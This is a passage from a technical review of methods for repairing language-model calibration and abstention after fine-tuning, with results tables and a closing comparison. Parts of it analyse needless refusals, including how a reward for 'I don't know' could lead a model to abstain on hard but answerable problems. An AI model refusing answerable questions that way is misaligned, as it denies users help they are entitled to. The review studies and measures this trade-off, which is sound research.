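Shi and colleagues repeated their mathematics training, but this time they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by altering ordinary problems, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. On an altered problem the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. These are the results without and with the replacement:

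| Model | Refusals, SelfAware (facts) | Refusals, UMWP (mathematics) | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

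The training contained only mathematics, so the SelfAware column shows that the remedy also worked on a task outside the training data. Before any reasoning training, these models had refused at most about 20% of unanswerable questions on average, so the three larger ones ended up far more cautious than they were originally.

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in its training data. At 30%, its refusal rate averaged about 0.9 across the three tests of unanswerable problems, and its accuracy on ordinary problems held up. At 50%, accuracy fell in most of the models. Qwen2.5-7B's average, for example, dropped from about 0.55 with no unanswerable problems to 0.45.

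The loss of accuracy is probably smaller than the AMC23 results suggest. Shi and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each question, but the test has only 40 questions, so the 1.5B model's ten-point drop equals four questions. Needless refusals are unlikely to be the cause, because the model refused only 4% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP. Its accuracy on the much larger GSM8K didn't change.

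The more serious gap is that Shi and colleagues tested only the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, and all their answerable tests were in mathematics or physics. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would therefore have scored a perfect 1.00 on SelfAware. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.99, but these results don't show whether it would still answer simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

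The new reward gives some reason to worry. Suppose a model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and would solve it with probability p if it is answerable. Abstaining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q) × p, so abstaining pays when

q / (1 − q) > p

If one problem in ten is unanswerable and the model cannot tell which ones, q is 0.1 and the left side is 0.11. The model then does best to abstain on any problem it has less than an 11% chance of solving, including answerable ones. That may be sensible, but it means the reward trains the model to abstain when a problem is hard as well as when information is missing. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged 87% to be correct, so some of the altered problems may also have been solvable.

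### Marking only what the model doesn't know

Another way to change the data is to keep the questions the same and adjust how much the model learns from each answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) does this for SFT, after first sampling five answers to each training question from Llama 3.2 3B. Questions the model always gets right have a weight of 1 in the training loss, and questions it never gets right have a weight of 1/6. For the questions it never gets right, the correct answer in the training data also ends with a marker meaning "I don't know". The trained model still answers every question, but adds the marker to some of its answers.

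This test also measured needless abstention. On new medical questions, the model trained with weighted examples attached the marker to 22% of its right answers and about 51% of its wrong ones, the latter calculated from the published precision. An older method called R-Tuning, which adds the marker without weighting the examples, marked 75% of right answers and about 90% of wrong ones. R-Tuning caught more errors, but it marked so many right answers that its warnings are of little use. Accuracy was 18.5% with the weighting and 20.4% after ordinary SFT.

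These medical questions resemble the training data. The paper reports that the weighting also improved how the model expressed uncertainty on question sets from outside the training data, including SelfAware.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also change the reward instead of the data. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with the squared-error penalty described earlier. If the model states confidence s, the reward is 1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one.

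In principle, this reward doesn't trade accuracy for calibration. If an answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence s equals q, which gives an average of q². For q = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 0.95 gives 0.43. Because q² grows with q, the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

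Damani and colleagues reported that RLCR improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others. Researchers who used RLCR as a baseline found it less accurate than GRPO, by about four points in mathematics and nine in science. Most of the four-point gap disappeared when the GRPO model also had to state its confidence, but the nine-point gap is harder to dismiss. The derivation can't rule out a real loss of accuracy, because training can miss the best policy even when the reward favours it.

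*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right target for confidence depends on when the model states it. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve the problem, so if three of eight attempts succeed, the target is 0.375 for all eight. After answering, the model can judge the particular attempt, so the target is 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The method asks for both estimates and rewards each against its own target, whereas DCPO trains a single estimate on a blend of the two targets. *CALIBER* also omits the division by the standard deviation that caused overconfidence in the gene experiment.

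On a mathematics test, their 7-billion-parameter model had less than half the ECE of the best method with a single estimate, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the most accurate method. It also had the lowest ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, which lay outside the training distribution. This is encouraging for transfer, but because the comparison was with other confidence rewards, it shows that one kind of calibration training transfers better than another, not whether training improved or worsened the model's confidence about trivia.

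### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often detect a missing detail early and then carry on regardless, so they designed a reward that penalises the carrying on:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × wasted share

A correct abstention counts as a correct response. The wasted share is the fraction of the reasoning that comes after the first sentence to mention missing information. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 5, writes 15 more sentences and then abstains. The wasted share is 0.75 and the reward is 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 6 instead, the reward is 0.92. A wrong answer receives at most 0.5.

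Four reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained on questions from AbstentionBench and a set of arithmetic problems with missing details, about 60% of them unanswerable. The table gives averages for the 4-billion-parameter models on other AbstentionBench questions. The third row shows models trained with a reward for correct responses alone.

| Training | Abstention recall, subjective or false premise | Abstention recall, other kinds | Accuracy, subjective or false-premise sets | Accuracy, other sets |
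|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Efficient-reasoning reward | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Correctness reward | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The simpler reward raised abstention more, so most of the increase seems to come from rewarding correct abstentions. The efficiency term shortened the models' reasoning by 44% on average, and it seems to have limited how often they abstained, which protected their accuracy.

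It is unclear how well the method protected accuracy, because the paper's figures on arithmetic problems look odd. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B answered 95.4% of the answerable problems correctly and abstained on 76.6% of the unanswerable ones. After 200 steps, those figures had fallen to 76.2% and 72.6%. Two of the other models lost about 20 points of accuracy between an early checkpoint and the final one. Either the extra training did harm, or the researchers scored the checkpoints differently.

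These results don't measure abstention on tasks the models weren't trained on, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks. Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran the trained models on five other benchmarks, including MMLU, but tested whether they could still answer, not whether they could abstain. They measured needless abstention in one comparison, on held-out questions of the trained kinds. The trained Qwen model abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions, and the probe method of Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, abstained on 33.3%.

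### Slowing down on surprising examples

If damage comes from how far training moves a model, changing the size of each training step could reduce it. FINCH changes only the learning rate, which sets that size. It makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the recent training loss, so steps are half as large when the loss is 4 as when it is 1. Prashant and colleagues, who developed FINCH, prove that the harm one step can do to an old task is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss. FINCH keeps that product about constant, whereas in ordinary training it becomes large when the loss is high.

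They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for three purposes and measured the Brier score of its stated confidence on TruthfulQA, which had no part in any of them. The table shows how much the score worsened, in points out of 100:

| Fine-tuned on | SFT | SFT with LoRA | SFT with a penalty on moving the weights | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented authors | 14.7 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| Instructions in Galician | 6.2 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
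| Chemistry questions | 1.4 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 2.6 |

FINCH did better than ordinary SFT in two cases and slightly worse in the third. It taught the new facts about as well, with 83.3% accuracy on questions about the authors compared with 83.5% for ordinary SFT. LoRA and the weight penalty mostly failed to limit the damage.

Some methods had smaller increases because they taught the model very little. One that ignores the most surprising tokens limited the increase to 1.9 points after training on the author facts, but the model's accuracy on those facts rose only from 53.5% to 53.8%.

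It's less clear that FINCH protects calibration itself. After ordinary SFT on the author facts, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points, which could explain most of the rise in the Brier score. After FINCH, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but the Brier score still rose by 9.1. So FINCH preserved most of what the model knew about common misconceptions, but the model's confidence got worse for some other reason. This comparison is rough because the accuracy and confidence tests used different prompts. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a large calibration gap remains, and they measured calibration only on this model.

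### Protecting earlier tasks during training

Continual learning, the study of training one model on a succession of tasks, has produced many methods for preserving old abilities. Shihab and colleagues tried ten of them on Llama-3 8B with their hardest sequence, which mixes legal questions, news topics and exam questions of rising difficulty. They kept the old conformal thresholds. Five of the eleven results, in percentage points:

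| Method | How it protects earlier tasks | Accuracy loss | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| PackNet | Reserves separate weights for each task | 3.5 | 30.2 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered before | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored examples | 2.9 | 24.6 |
| Replay | Mixes in stored examples (5%) | 1.7 | 22.8 |

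All ten mitigations cut the accuracy loss by almost half or more, but the coverage loss was still at least 22.8 points with each of them. A developer who chose among them by accuracy alone would think the problem was nearly solved.

A-GEM's results are the most useful in the table for assessing the theory of gradient conflict. The method stores a few hundred examples of each earlier task, and whenever an update would raise the average loss on them, it removes the conflicting part, much as PCGrad does. This prevented about 65% of the accuracy loss but only 26% of the coverage loss. If conflict with the earlier tasks caused most of the damage to coverage, A-GEM should have prevented more of it. The test isn't decisive, because a small store of examples gives only an estimate of the gradient, and updates can harm some examples while the average improves. But it suggests that developers can't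 expect to fix confidence by removing conflicts between training losses.

These methods used examples or other information from every task they protected, and they weren't designed for tasks the developer hadn't thought of.

### Refitting the threshold afterwards

A much simpler remedy in the same experiment leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and sets a new conformal threshold for each task. With 200 labelled questions held out from training, the threshold is the 181st highest of the probabilities that the fine-tuned model gives to their right answers. If a new question comes from the same source, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 201st when added to those 200. It therefore has at least a 181/201 chance, or just over 90%, of being at or above the threshold, however much fine-tuning has distorted the probabilities.

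The calculation needs the labels because it uses the probability of the correct answer. Without them, the developer could see that the new model is more confident than the old one, but not whether that confidence is justified.

Shihab and colleagues compared this with cheaper options, again on Llama-3 8B and the mixed sequence:

| After training | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep the old thresholds | 33.1 |
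| One new threshold, from the latest task's examples | 12.8 |
| A new temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold, from all tasks' examples together | 5.6 |
| A new threshold for each task | 1.8 |

Even 50 labelled questions per task brought the loss down to 4.8 points, and 1,000 brought it down to 0.6.

A shared threshold does worse because it guarantees coverage only on average. If half the questions are about law and half are about medicine, 98% coverage in law and 82% in medicine average to the target of 90%, but a doctor using the system gets an 18% failure rate, nearly twice the intended 10%. Temperature scaling fits a single number to the whole range of probabilities, which does not ensure that the right proportion of true answers falls on the permitted side of a threshold.

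One of the paper's tables lists an accuracy loss of 1.9 points with the new thresholds, while another lists 8 points for the same model and sequence. A threshold can't change which answer the model ranks first, so the 8-point figure, which matches training without mitigation, must be the right one for this method alone. Keeping both accuracy and coverage requires combining the thresholds with a method such as replay. Shihab and colleagues report that the combination works with all ten methods.

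The proof applies to any classification task with suitable labelled questions, whether or not the model was trained on that task. But spillovers are a problem largely because they appear in tasks the developer didn't think to check. A developer who fine-tunes a model on film reviews, for example, is unlikely to have 200 labelled legal questions ready.

### Why thresholds and scales don't carry over

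Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested whether a threshold on stated confidence can be borrowed from a task that has labels. The experiment involved no fine-tuning, so it shows how much thresholds differ between tasks even when the model stays the same.

Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, so that at most 20% of the answers above the threshold were wrong. Shen then tested five models on TruthfulQA, and all five exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the TruthfulQA questions and got about half of those answers wrong.

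Rescaling confidence separately for each task helped some models. Gemma 3 12B went from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but it then answered only 35% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over the limit.

No rescaling could have made Llama's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because a rescaling that always maps higher confidence to higher confidence keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a wrong answer and 80% confident in a right one. Halving both gives 45% and 40%, so any threshold that admits the right answer still admits the wrong one. Shen proves that all such rescalings leave AUROC unchanged, along with the available trade-offs between answering more and erring less. If fine-tuning has mixed up the order, the developer needs a new source of information about which answers are wrong, such as further training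 or a probe.

Temperature scaling has a further limit when a model states its confidence as a single number. The method divides the log-odds by the temperature, so 90% confidence becomes 50.5% at a temperature of 100 and never falls below 50%. Small models are often right less than half the time. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the ARC questions right, and the best temperature only reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, reduced it to 0.030. However, the AUROC was 0.52, so the adjusted confidence reflected the model's low overall accuracy but was nearly useless for telling its few right answers from its wrong ones.

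Shen also tested when 200 labelled questions are enough to guarantee, with 95% certainty, that a model's error rate stays within a limit. They were enough for only three of 22 combinations of model and test at a limit of 20%, and for none at 10%. A labelled sample large enough to repair average calibration can still be far too small to certify that a model is safe to use unsupervised.

### Does confidence training transfer?

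Training a model on examples of well-judged confidence could avoid the need for labels from every task. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* tests how far this skill generalizes, using the GPT-4.1-mini training described earlier. The training questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics and trivia. The target confidence for an answer was the accuracy of sampled answers with the same level of agreement. This method also relied on labels, which were used to convert agreement into accuracy. Without that step, ECE on new questions of the trained kinds was 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the full method.

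A second version also trained the model to say which of two questions it was more likely to get right. These are the results on three subjects that neither version included:

| Test | ECE before | ECE, stated confidence only | ECE, both skills | AUROC before | AUROC, stated confidence only | AUROC, both skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
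| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

So the training transfers to other subjects, but less reliably than you would expect from the gains on familiar questions. Calibration on TruthfulQA, which was good to begin with, got worse. AUROC rose on all three tests, which is the more valuable result because rescaling can't achieve it.

Models trained only to compare questions generally didn't get better at stating their confidence, and models trained only to state their confidence generally didn't get better at comparing questions. Training on both tasks together further improved stated confidence in GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama became slightly worse at comparing questions than when it was trained on comparison alone. A model that has learned to state well-calibrated confidence therefore may not abstain at the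 right times. The experiment also doesn't show whether the improvement would survive another round of fine-tuning for a different purpose.

### The remedies side by side

In this table, an untouched task is one that neither the fine-tuning nor the remedy trained on. Several remedies come from earlier sections.

| Method | Target | Effect on untouched tasks | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
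| Unanswerable problems in mathematics training | Lost abstention | Refusals on unanswerable factual questions up 19 to 93 points | 0 to 5 points on school arithmetic; needless refusals on facts unknown | Moderate: four small models, one-sided test |
| Weighting examples by prior knowledge | Wrong answers without a warning | Reported gains on outside question sets | Up to 2 points of accuracy; marks 4% to 22% of right answers | Moderate on familiar questions |
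| CogCalib | Overconfidence from known examples | ECE of 3.5 to 9.5 points on four subjects, against 17.6 to 23.4 | None seen | Moderate: the best version, on one model |
| RLCR | Overconfidence after RLVR | Better calibration, according to its developers | None to 9 points of accuracy | Mixed |
| CALIBER | Overconfidence after RLVR | Lower ECE than rival rewards on science and trivia | Up to 2.1 points of accuracy | Moderate: no comparison with the starting model |
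| DCPO | Overconfidence after RLVR | No clean test | None seen | Mixed: a later experiment found no gain in ECE |
| Efficient-reasoning reward | Lost abstention | Accuracy held up; no test of abstention | Small, or about 20 points on arithmetic | Weak for spillover |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Guessing | Results come from the trained kind of problem | Small at first, steep for heavy penalties | Good on the trained task |
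| Reward-model fixes (PPO-M, PPO-C) | Inflated stated confidence | No clean test, because the prompts were broad | Little or none | Good for ECE; AUROC stayed near chance |
| Extra weight on spread in preference tuning | Sharpened probabilities | No clean test, because the data were broad | Little accuracy | Moderate: one starting model |
| FINCH | Forgetting | Smaller rise in Brier score after two trainings, larger after a third | Almost none | Weak: one 4B model |
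| SEAT | Abstention lost while learning facts | 95% abstention on unanswerable questions, against 0% | Almost none | Moderate: two models |
| Replay, A-GEM, EWC and similar | Forgetting of earlier tasks | Not designed for them | Stored examples or extra computation | Good evidence that coverage stays low |
| Neuron restoration | Lost abstention | Wider refusal gap on four of five tests | Many needless refusals on the fifth | Moderate |
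| AbstentionOPSD | Low abstention | Abstention up 11 to 39 points, averaged over mathematics, history and science | 1 to 4 points of accuracy | Good, but perhaps not a repair |
| Blending tuned and base weights | Overconfidence after instruction tuning | No clean test; much lower ECE on exams | Weaker instruction following | Moderate |
| New threshold for each task | Lost coverage | Works in theory wherever labels exist | About 200 labelled questions per task | Strong for classification |
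| Temperature or Platt scaling | Inflated confidence | Needs labels from each task | The same labels | Strong for ECE; proof that AUROC can't improve |
| Training on stated confidence | Poor stated confidence | AUROC up on three subjects; ECE better on two, worse on one | No change in accuracy | Fairly good, but not tested as a repair |
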